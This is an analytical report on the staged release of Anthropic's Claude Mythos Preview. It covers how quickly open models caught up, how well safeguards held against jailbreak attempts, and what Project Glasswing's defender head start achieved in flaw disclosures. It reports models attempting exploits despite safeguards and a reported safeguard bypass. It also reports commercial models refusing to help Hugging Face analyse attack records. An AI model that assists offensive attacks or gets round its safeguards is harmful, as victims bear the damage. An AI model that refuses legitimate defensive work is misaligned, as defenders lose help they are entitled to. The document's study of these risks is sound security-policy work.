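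The lag of 4 to 7 months also does not establish that open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November, 4 to 7 months after 7 April. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before Mythos Preview and warned that its result could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM-5.3 is the first real evidence on whether they would. It was out by the end of September, so Barry's lag of at least six months would make it equal to the closed frontier of March or earlier, just before the Mythos announcement. Anthropic rates it slightly higher, describing it as Mythos-class. The company benefits when governments worry about open Chinese models, but it is also in effect admitting that withholding Mythos Preview no longer kept this level of ability from anybody who could run GLM-5.3.

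Open models can also fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind closed ones. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, an open model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed model can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend. If progress has permanently sped up, that fraction could shrink even if the lag in months stays the same.

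This may be why people disagree about whether China is catching up. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that for a year, evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, while commentators have kept saying they are closing the gap.

### Why an attacker's wait is different

A lag between release dates shows only when a model with a certain score became available, not when a particular attacker could use it for a particular attack.

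Running costs will delay very few people. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts are useful only if the model doesn't get stuck at the same step every time. Commey points out that these prices exclude the attacker's labour and the cost of getting access to a target.

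Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A state agency can buy or rent those, but most criminals would struggle to do so discreetly. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after announcing the model, so the download made no difference to many people.

But Moonshot also offered hosted access from the first day, which requires no special hardware. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before the weights came out, and found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks. An attacker who didn't mind Moonshot seeing the requests would therefore not have needed the 64 accelerators. The hardware requirement mainly delays people who want to use a strong model privately.

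How long an attacker must wait for a useful open model can depend on the attacker's skill. The security firm Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, concludes that open models now lack reliability over long operations more than they lack knowledge of security. At the end of 2025, every model with a public score on Irregular's test had scored 0%. Closed models began to solve parts of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too. An experienced attacker can take over when a model gets stuck or makes a mistake, and may have been able to use GLM-5.2 productively in June, whereas a beginner would have to wait for a model that can finish the job alone.

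The surrounding software makes a similar difference. Riegler and colleagues showed that a weak model could find planted flaws when experts built most of the system around it. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A well-funded group would do that tuning. The benchmark lag may be longer than such a group would need to catch up, and it is probably shorter than everyone else would need.

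Commey assumes that attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at a constant rate. That assumption fits open-weight models badly, because everyone who can run a new one gets it on the same day. At his rate, 62% of sophisticated attackers would still have lacked a substitute six months after the Mythos announcement. If GLM-5.3 was good enough for their purposes, the actual share was close to zero.

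### How the withholding ended

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview with safeguards, without waiting for competitors to make that level of capability common. It kept a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, for selected users, and never made Mythos Preview itself public. Anthropic had promised to wait until safeguards were ready, and the release came 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. GPT-2 had stayed partly withheld for 264 days, more than four times as long.

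OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives an idea of how much capability that restriction withholds. It describes AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra took over the network in every run it completed, as did the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

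The test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. No human defenders responded, the testers had disabled one important Windows protection, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, OpenAI has sold subscribers a model with this capability while trying to stop them from using it.

Safeguards withhold a capability from a person only until that person gets past them. Anthropic or OpenAI can later tighten the safeguards or close an account.

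The safeguards have held fairly well, but the evidence is thin. In June, the US government ordered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, reportedly because somebody had got round the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues report that the government lifted the order on 30 June after CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had argued that the flaws found by getting round the safeguards were simple and that other public models could find them too.

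GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one, and OpenAI can ban a user who keeps trying. An attack like the one on Zero Energy also takes hours of forbidden work, so a single answer is of little use. The safeguards probably stop most amateurs but only slow professionals, who can try many times from many accounts.

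Safeguards also keep the capability from some of the people who should have it. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face never named the providers. The team completed the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Nobody has measured how often safeguards block victims of an attack in this way.

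### Who waits, and for how long

Withholding Mythos Preview delayed other leading AI companies very little. OpenAI was close behind after three weeks, and by July four public closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, state agencies and the best-organised criminals waited at most about six months for an open-weight model roughly as capable as the withheld one. Some may have had an adequate substitute much earlier, through theft, borrowed access or a good system built around a weaker model. Criminals with less money and skill must wait until somebody packages such a model for them, or until smaller models reach the same level. That will probably take months longer, but there is no good estimate. People with no skill face the longest delay, because they need a model that can carry out an attack by itself and a provider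 that lets them use it for that.

The delay also affects people who wanted the model for defence. Anthropic's terms have excluded Chinese and Russian companies since before Mythos Preview existed, so firms such as Huawei and Kaspersky have to rely on other developers. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, got no access to Mythos Preview either. Commey assumes that the wider population of defenders waits about 17 months on average, four months longer than sophisticated attackers, but he did not measure either figure.

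Gorsky argues that African organisations may be unable to catch up at all. Africa has 18% of the world's population but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. In 2023, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals and the United States had 482,985. Training people and building power stations take years, while Anthropic expected models like Mythos Preview to spread within 6 to 12 months. Gorsky misdates the start of Project Glasswing to autumn 2025, and his claim that it included no African organisation is hard to check because Anthropic has not named most of the participants. But his argument about skills doesn't depend on who was invited, since an African bank can download GLM-5.3 and still have nobody who can use it to protect its systems.

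Almost everyone with enough skill and hardware will eventually reach the level Mythos Preview had in April 2026, but reaching the frontier is much harder because it keeps moving. By the time an open model had arguably matched Mythos Preview, OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra and placed new restrictions on its strongest cyber functions.

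## When delay protects and when it only postpones harm

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview probably kept its abilities from the best-equipped attackers for about six months at most. The delay has some value even if nobody uses it to repair vulnerable systems, because it prevents attacks that would have happened in those months. But the danger is just as large when the delay ends unless somebody has repaired those systems. Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of this problem whenever they find a flaw in somebody else's software.

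### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it at once or report it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) compares these choices in an invented case where the vendor needs six months to release a patch and attackers need three months to build an attack from a published flaw. Publishing immediately would give attackers three months to exploit the vendor's customers before the patch arrives. Waiting for the patch would protect the customers, provided that attackers don't discover the flaw themselves.

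However, a vendor with unlimited time may not hurry to release a patch. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that sets the disclosure deadline and a vendor that decides when to patch. The vendor typically patched later than was best for society, so the public body did better by shortening the protected period before disclosure. Giving the vendor more time did not always produce a better patch. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites other research finding that disclosure leads vendors to patch sooner.

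Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw it reports. If the vendor repairs it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. Willis (2025), who announced a change to this policy, pointed out that a flaw remains open for users until they install the update. If the flaw is in a component such as a chip driver, companies that use the component in their products must add the repair to their own software before users can install it.

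*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions under which reporting a flaw privately works. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The vendor must patch it before somebody else finds it. And users must have time to install the update before attackers can work out an exploit from the patch.

AI can shorten the time defenders have to fix a flaw and install the patch before attackers exploit it. *SoK*, a 2026 preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues on AI in vulnerability research, cites an older estimate that other people rediscover only 5.7% of privately held, publicly unknown flaws each year. At a constant rate, that gives about a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy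 ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public. Mythos Preview has also written browser exploits from published patches within hours.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that a researcher named Anand thinks people who find flaws should push for much shorter deadlines, because others probably know about the flaws too. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives some theoretical support for this, since in its model disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws, and AI makes searching easier.

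Public records don't yet show the old system breaking down. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days. The median time from report to patch stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only 28 repaired flaws. Attacks have not sped up noticeably either. Among flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022. Attackers may not be using the new models much, or defenders may be keeping up, but the records can't show which.

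Commey compares a defender-first release to this kind of private reporting. The developer corresponds to the finder, and an attacker who obtains a substitute model corresponds to someone who rediscovers the flaw. The comparison is useful, but a vendor that receives a private report knows what to repair, whereas a partner that receives a model still has to find the flaws. Attackers are also expected to obtain a substitute sooner than somebody would rediscover a flaw. At the rate Commey assumes for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 a year, about 21% of them would have a substitute within 90 days, which is around 15 times the chance that somebody rediscovers a particular flaw in the same period.

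### Who waits longer

Withholding a model delays defenders as well as attackers. A well-funded attacker can steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, but a hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't. Commey therefore gives ordinary defenders a substitution rate of 0.70 a year, which is lower than the rate for sophisticated attackers.

He measures the effect by counting how long each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. At his discount rate of 0.35 a year, a group with substitution rate *r* gets *r*/(*r* + 0.35) of the access that immediate publication would have given it. That is 73% for sophisticated attackers and 67% for ordinary defenders. Withholding reduces access for both groups, but more for defenders, as it does whenever attackers find substitutes faster. With these inputs, the attackers' advantage is modest, equivalent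 to about two months of access.

Commey's other measure is how much an immediate release would have added by a given date, which also depends on how useful the model is to each group. He sets usefulness at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. After one year, immediate release would have added 0.43 for the attackers and 0.47 for the defenders.

For roughly the first seven months, withholding the model deprives sophisticated attackers of more than it does ordinary defenders, because most attackers haven't yet found a substitute and the model is slightly more useful to them than to defenders. After that, defenders lose more. If Commey's inputs are roughly right, a delay of a few months is therefore easier to justify than one of several years.

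Withholding a model can delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers and still be better than publishing it, because it also hinders opportunistic attackers, who make little effort to find substitutes.

### The chance that defenders finish first

In a defender-first release, selected defenders don't have to wait for a substitute, but they gain a head start only if they deploy protections before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone.

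Commey calculates the chance of this from three inputs. The selected defenders deploy protection at a constant average rate of *m* per year, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of *s* per year, and the window lasts *t* years. Either deployment or substitution ends the race, and together they occur at a rate of *m* + *s*. The chance that at least one of them happens within the window is therefore 1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*). When one does happen, the chance that it is deployment is the defenders' share of the total rate, *m*/(*m* + *s*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that defenders finish first:

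*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*))

Commey's baseline has *m* = 2.5, which means that deployment takes about five months on average, and *s* = 0.95. The window for Mythos Preview lasted 63 days, so *t* is 63/365, or 0.173. The first part of the formula is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 0.45, so the chance that deployment happens in time is about 0.33. With these inputs, the window is more likely to fail because it closes before either side succeeds (55%) than because attackers obtain a substitute first (12%).

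In another of Commey's examples, defenders are slow (*m* = 0.5) and attackers are quick (*s* = 4). A one-year window then gives defenders only an 11% chance of acting before attackers obtain a substitute. Extending the window would barely help, because attackers obtain a substitute first in about 88% of cases.

The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate. The table applies the formula to all four combinations of these values.

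| Deployment rate *m* | Substitution rate *s* | 63 days | Six months | One year | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 33% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 26% | 37% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 8% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Over 63 days, the defenders' speed matters much more than the attackers'. With quick defenders, making the attackers four times faster lowers the chance of success from 33% to 26%, while making the defenders five times slower lowers it to 8%.

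The 33% figure may be too pessimistic for Mythos Preview. In Commey's model, the window ends when the developer publishes open weights, and attackers get the capability that day. Anthropic instead ended its 63-day window by releasing Claude Fable 5, which it hosts behind safeguards. To the extent that the safeguards worked, the partners kept their head start until attackers found a substitute elsewhere.

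### Four release policies

A head start is only one of the things that a release decision affects. Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, which the provider can monitor and withdraw;
- a defender-first window that ends with safeguarded open weights;
- immediate open weights with safeguards;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

Each policy's score is the benefit from using the model, minus the harm from attacks and a one-time loss for publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. The harm grows faster than attackers' lead over defenders.

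With the baseline inputs, the defender-first window scores highest at −1.07, just above safeguarded open weights at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

Each of the four policies is best under some conditions. Minimally restricted weights are best when very few opportunistic attackers would misuse the model, because safeguards would then mainly get in the way of legitimate users. Safeguarded open weights are best when misuse would be moderate, and the defender-first window is best when there would be more. Controlled access is best when misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers would be slow to find substitutes.

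Commey compared the policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, then repeated the comparison with narrower and wider input ranges. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of the combinations with the narrow ranges, 18.3% with the middle ones and 32.3% with the wide ones. Safeguarded open weights came out best most often in all three cases, though by only about one percentage point with the wide ranges. Because these percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, they aren't probabilities that each policy is best.

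The ranking also depends on inputs that have little to do with delay. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring more than four times as much everyday benefit as controlled access. That ratio may be reasonable for a programme with about 200 members, such as Project Glasswing, but it seems too high for a hosted model that anybody can buy. When Commey varied the extra benefit from openness, controlled access ranked first in 31.5% of the combinations at the lowest value and 6.5% at the highest. People who expect attackers to catch up at the same speed could therefore still disagree about release because they value open models differently.

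### The case for broad release and the case for permanent control

Broad release is easiest to defend when the most feared attackers already have a substitute. If a foreign intelligence agency has an equally good model, withholding a new one deprives defenders of a tool without hindering the agency. Commey also argues that many independent maintainers can protect software, languages and countries that a few selected organisations would miss.

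Some evidence suggests that wider participation produces more discoveries. According to Lbath and colleagues, public vulnerability records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. But records that vendors issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from outside bodies such as bug bounty programmes rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI so far. An AI developer can give those owners access without publishing the model.

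The developer's own interests may also favour withholding too much, because controlled access protects its subscription revenue and it doesn't bear the losses of defenders who lack access. Commey applies the same reasoning to companies that publish weights, since they can gain users and weaken competitors while other people bear the harm from misuse.

The case for permanent control depends on attackers who would never get the capability unless the developer released it. An opportunistic criminal who won't look for a substitute is no less dangerous if the developer publishes the weights after two years, so the delay only postpones the harm unless defenders have repaired enough by then. A developer can also release a withheld model later, but it cannot take back published weights. In Commey's model, severe misuse or a large irreversible loss can make control better than broad release, no matter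 how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

Release may also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After one year, an immediate release has added 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders', because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. If no protection against a danger is possible, *m* is zero, and a head start has no chance of success however long the window lasts.

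The weakness of this case is that a developer controls only its own model. According to Anthropic, an open model had reached the level of Mythos Preview within six months, so one company's permanent control would have kept the capability from attackers only if other developers had cooperated. Controlled models can also fail disastrously, for example if somebody compromises the provider. Commey's baseline assumes that such failures do no harm. As he increased the assumed harm across his middle range, the share of combinations in which controlled access was the best option fell from 25.8% to 12.7%.

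### A race between attacker and defender

Landolt and colleagues study the same decision as a game. A developer first chooses how long only defenders will have access to a new model. An attacker then tries to exploit up to three flaws over 48 weekly rounds, while a defender tries to repair them first. Each can try one action per round, and the chance that it succeeds depends on which model that player has.

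The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install it gradually over nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can skip both steps by working backwards from a shipped patch. An attacker with a working exploit can use it in every remaining round, but the damage falls as more users install the patch. The developer wants to reduce the damage but loses something each week it withholds the model from the public.

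When both sides have the same model, a better model helps the defender only slightly. Attacks rise from 0.27 per round with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while the defender's score improves only from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, attacks fall to 0.26 per round and the defender's score improves to −9.47.

The average time for each step is one divided by its chance of success, so the published chances show why early access helps. The table gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw, not counting the attacker's shortcut through the patch.

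| Models used | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides | 12 | 13 |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7 | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 for the attacker, Mythos Preview for the defender | 12 | 10 |

Early access puts the defender ahead again. The table also suggests that the defender's extra steps, which Landolt and colleagues use to explain the rise in attacks, are not the whole explanation, because with GPT-4o the defender finishes first despite them. The attacker takes the lead as models improve because the estimated chance of writing an exploit in a given week rises from 4% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rises proportionally less, from 9% to 31%. Users also install patches no faster with better models.

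Landolt and colleagues estimated those chances by having the language model GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and convert benchmark results into weekly chances of success. They also tested other values within the range of the panel's disagreement, and early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. But five roles played by one model probably share its mistakes, so their disagreement may understate the real uncertainty.

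For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks when the two sides competed over two flaws, and it reduced attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. With one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. The best length also depends on the weekly cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume because the real cost isn't public. They present the result as support for giving defenders early access and don't claim to know the right number of days.

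The game also assumes that attackers can't obtain a substitute during the window, so they stay one generation behind until the developer releases the model, however long that takes. This leaves out the risk that competitors will make the window useless, which is one of the main arguments against withholding a model.

### Where the models differ and what to measure

For Mythos Preview, both models favour early access for defenders under their central assumptions, but they disagree about how long it should last and how often immediate release would be better. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about what attackers can do. Setting *s* to zero in Commey's formula puts his attackers at the same disadvantage as those in the game. This raises the chance that defenders finish first only slightly for a 63-day window, from 33% to 35%, but much more for longer windows, from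 58% to 68% for 168 days and from 70% to 92% for a full year.

When the window is short, the most important thing to measure is how quickly defenders turn access into protection. Commey's deployment rate of 2.5 a year implies a median time of about 101 days. That falls within the 96 to 119 days that Lbath and colleagues found between a report and a patch, so it seems realistic for writing and releasing a patch, but it leaves out the time users take to install the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which updates to some company software took more than six months to reach 90% of machines. If installation took an average of nine weeks after the patch came out, the chance of full protection within the 63-day window would fall from 33% to about 12%.

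The deployment rate may also fall when defenders find more flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue that keeps growing if flaws arrive faster than an organisation can fix them. A team that can repair 10 flaws a month but learns of 15 will be 30 behind after six months. Commey's deployment rate stays the same however many flaws the model finds, and the game has no more than three flaws, so both could overestimate what a longer window achieves.

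A longer window might slow defenders down, since Arora and colleagues found that vendors work faster towards an earlier deadline. Neither Commey nor Landolt and colleagues account for this effect. Mosk notes that publishing a flaw or its patch brings more attacks in the short run, although a repair also prevents attackers who hadn't found the flaw from exploiting it.

The longer the delay, the more important it is to know when attackers obtain a substitute. Attackers won't report this, so researchers have to infer it from the release dates and test results of other models. They would also need to know how many people would attack only if the model were freely available, and how much protection ordinary defenders would add if they had the model. Commey lists all three as unmeasured.

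He suggests ending a defender-first window when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a set date. Anthropic instead tied the release of a public model to its own safeguards. Such safeguards can be ready long before the partners have finished their repairs, and they don't stop an attacker who has an open model of similar strength.

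## What the head start under Project Glasswing achieved

Many of the launch partners in Project Glasswing had used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so their head start was longer than the 63 days between the announcement and the release of Claude Fable 5. Public records give fairly good evidence about the flaws the partners disclosed and weaker evidence about attacks, but they don't show whether users installed the fixes.

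### Members and terms

Mosk counts twelve launch partners because he adds Anthropic to the 11 organisations it named. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined the original group of about 50, and the expansion on 2 June added about 150 organisations. Members could spend their share of the $100 million in credits on defensive work for their own software and for open-source software.

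Anthropic chose members based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group added suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

These later members had very little time before Fable 5 came out on 9 June. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and a week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it evidently considered sufficient. After that, the June group's head start depended on how well those safeguards worked and how soon rivals caught up.

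### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released two weeks after the announcement, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 that Mozilla found with Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. That makes the fixes more valuable, because a skilled attacker could have found the flaws without the model.

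Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, made much slower progress. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 of them. By 22 May, the model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious (high or critical severity). Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious. But Anthropic had reported only 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

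Bruce Schneier called it weird that so few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security). The low number is less strange than he suggests, since maintainers were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic's disclosure policy gives them. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But it admitted a shortage of people to do the work, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

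Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but Anthropic's update did not include the number they had repaired. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported open-source flaws of any severity, or about 6%, and that this was less than 1% of everything the programme had found. The second percentage is misleading because the total includes flaws in the partners' software, but the 97 patches exclude the partners' unreported repairs.

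Even on generous assumptions, an estimated three quarters or so of the serious flaws that the model had found in open-source software were still unrepaired when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. Anthropic had counted 75 patched flaws on 22 May, 18 days earlier, and said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out the slowest cases, because maintainers had not finished them. The estimate nevertheless applies it to every flaw, and assumes that on 22 May Anthropic had also reported the other 827 serious flaws it was preparing to disclose. At a constant rate, maintainers would then have patched 72% of the outstanding flaws by 9 June. With the 75 already patched, that makes about 1,000 of the expected 3,900.

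Large software makers disclosed far more serious flaws after the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 notable organisations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before the announcement. But some of those organisations, such as Adobe and Samsung, were not launch partners, and Epoch AI warns that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the increase.

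### Firms with and without access

Mosk tried to isolate the effect of access by comparing 13 firms that had it (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded throughout. The Chinese firms make similar products, including phones, routers and operating systems. His data include all 176,384 vulnerabilities published with a standard public identifier between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 listed only in China's national database.

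His method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in disclosures among firms without access from the change among firms with it, which removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a worldwide rise in bug hunting. He measured the change on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling a small firm's disclosures counts about as much as doubling a large firm's. The estimated effect over the six months after the launch was 0.784 (a factor of e^0.784, or 2.19), so disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times.

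The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months hardly changed. The firms' own teams also found more of the flaws, about 32 per firm each month, up from 4.

Mosk repeated the comparison in several ways. The table converts his estimates into percentages.

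| Version of the comparison | Months covered | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms (main result) | October 2025 to September 2026 | +120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he names | October 2025 to September 2026 | +90% |
| Giving more weight to firms with many flaws | October 2025 to September 2026 | +211% |
| Separating the period since Claude Opus 4.6 appeared | October 2025 to September 2026 | +63% |
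| Allowing firms with access their own long-term trend | January 2024 to September 2026 | +99% |
| 26 large firms outside China | October 2025 to May 2026 | +40% |
| Imaginary launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | −3% |

The imaginary launch had no effect, as expected if nothing else was making the two groups diverge. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms also made little difference. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about 46% to 229%.

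The comparison with large firms outside China gives a much smaller increase, mainly because it covers only the first two months after the launch. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also fairly small in those months, averaging about 46%, and grew from June onwards. In the summer, firms probably published some flaws they had found in the spring. But by then, firms with access could also use Fable 5 and other new American models that were closed to Chinese firms, so Mythos Preview may not have caused the whole increase.

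The 63% figure comes from Mosk's attempt to separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms could not use either. It is probably too low, because it counts March's growth as part of the earlier period, although launch partners were already using Mythos Preview by March. The 40% figure may also be too low. The 26 firms in that comparison include Cloudflare, which Anthropic reported in May had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations that had access from the start, so more of them could be among the 26.

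Mosk also added Russian firms to the comparison, but they contributed only ten flaws and did not change the result. The main estimate therefore depends on Chinese firms, which follow different rules. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days and has barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. If the government had tightened those rules after the launch, firms with access would have looked better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this, and Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before.

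Repairs did not slow noticeably either. Mosk studied flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at firms with access. However, the Initiative publishes a flaw only after the vendor has repaired it, so the worst delays would not appear in his data. His main result implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws partners said they had found by May. A large backlog could therefore exist without affecting his results.

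This is a working paper by a single author, and Anthropic chose the firms that got access. They are some of the world's largest software makers and might have responded to better AI faster than other firms anyway. Mosk counts the flaws that firms disclosed, and nobody knows how many remain.

### Attacks on the disclosed flaws

The surge in disclosures could have led to more attacks, so Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers have exploited. Before the launch, 1.4% of the flaws at firms with access were exploited within a month of being published. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share at Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably relative to the number at the large firms outside China.

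The share of published flaws that were exploited could fall even if attackers exploited as many as before, because the firms were publishing many more. If a firm publishes 29 flaws a month, a share of 1.4% means about 0.4 exploited flaws. If the firm then publishes 65 a month and attackers still exploit 0.4 of them, the share falls to about 0.6%. That drop of 0.8 points is nearly all of the 0.9-point drop that Mosk found.

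Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Measured over three months instead of one, the fall relative to Chinese firms was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also rests on few cases, since attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication. His count of exploited flaws is precise enough to rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

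Zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws were published, followed the same pattern. At the firms with access, their share of published flaws fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms, but their number did not fall measurably. If the firms had been finding flaws just before attackers could use them, the number should have fallen too. It may be too early to see a drop, because attackers had developed most of the following months' zero-days before the launch, and the firms with access have only about four a month.

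By the autumn, the head start had not visibly reduced attacks, and the extra disclosures had not visibly increased them. The repairs may become more valuable as strong models spread. If a firm repaired a flaw in June and its customers installed the update, an attacker who starts looking for flaws in October with an open model such as GLM-5.3 cannot use that flaw against them. Mosk has no data on how many customers installed the updates.

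### Researchers, companies and countries left out

Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, had to compete with vendors that did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers. Those who had previously worked only on code from the firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were just as likely as before to report something in a given month.

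Mosk concludes that these researchers moved to code that the vendors were not yet searching with the model, and that this gave users of other software some protection. The average loss was small. The 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on code from the firms with access each found about one fewer flaw there every two years. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, because the monthly estimates were already drifting down in 2025.

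Researchers who live on bounties competed with other outsiders as well as with vendors' own teams. Outsiders' reports to the firms with access roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. Mosk has not yet measured how researchers' income changed, which matters more to those who live on bounties than the number of reports.

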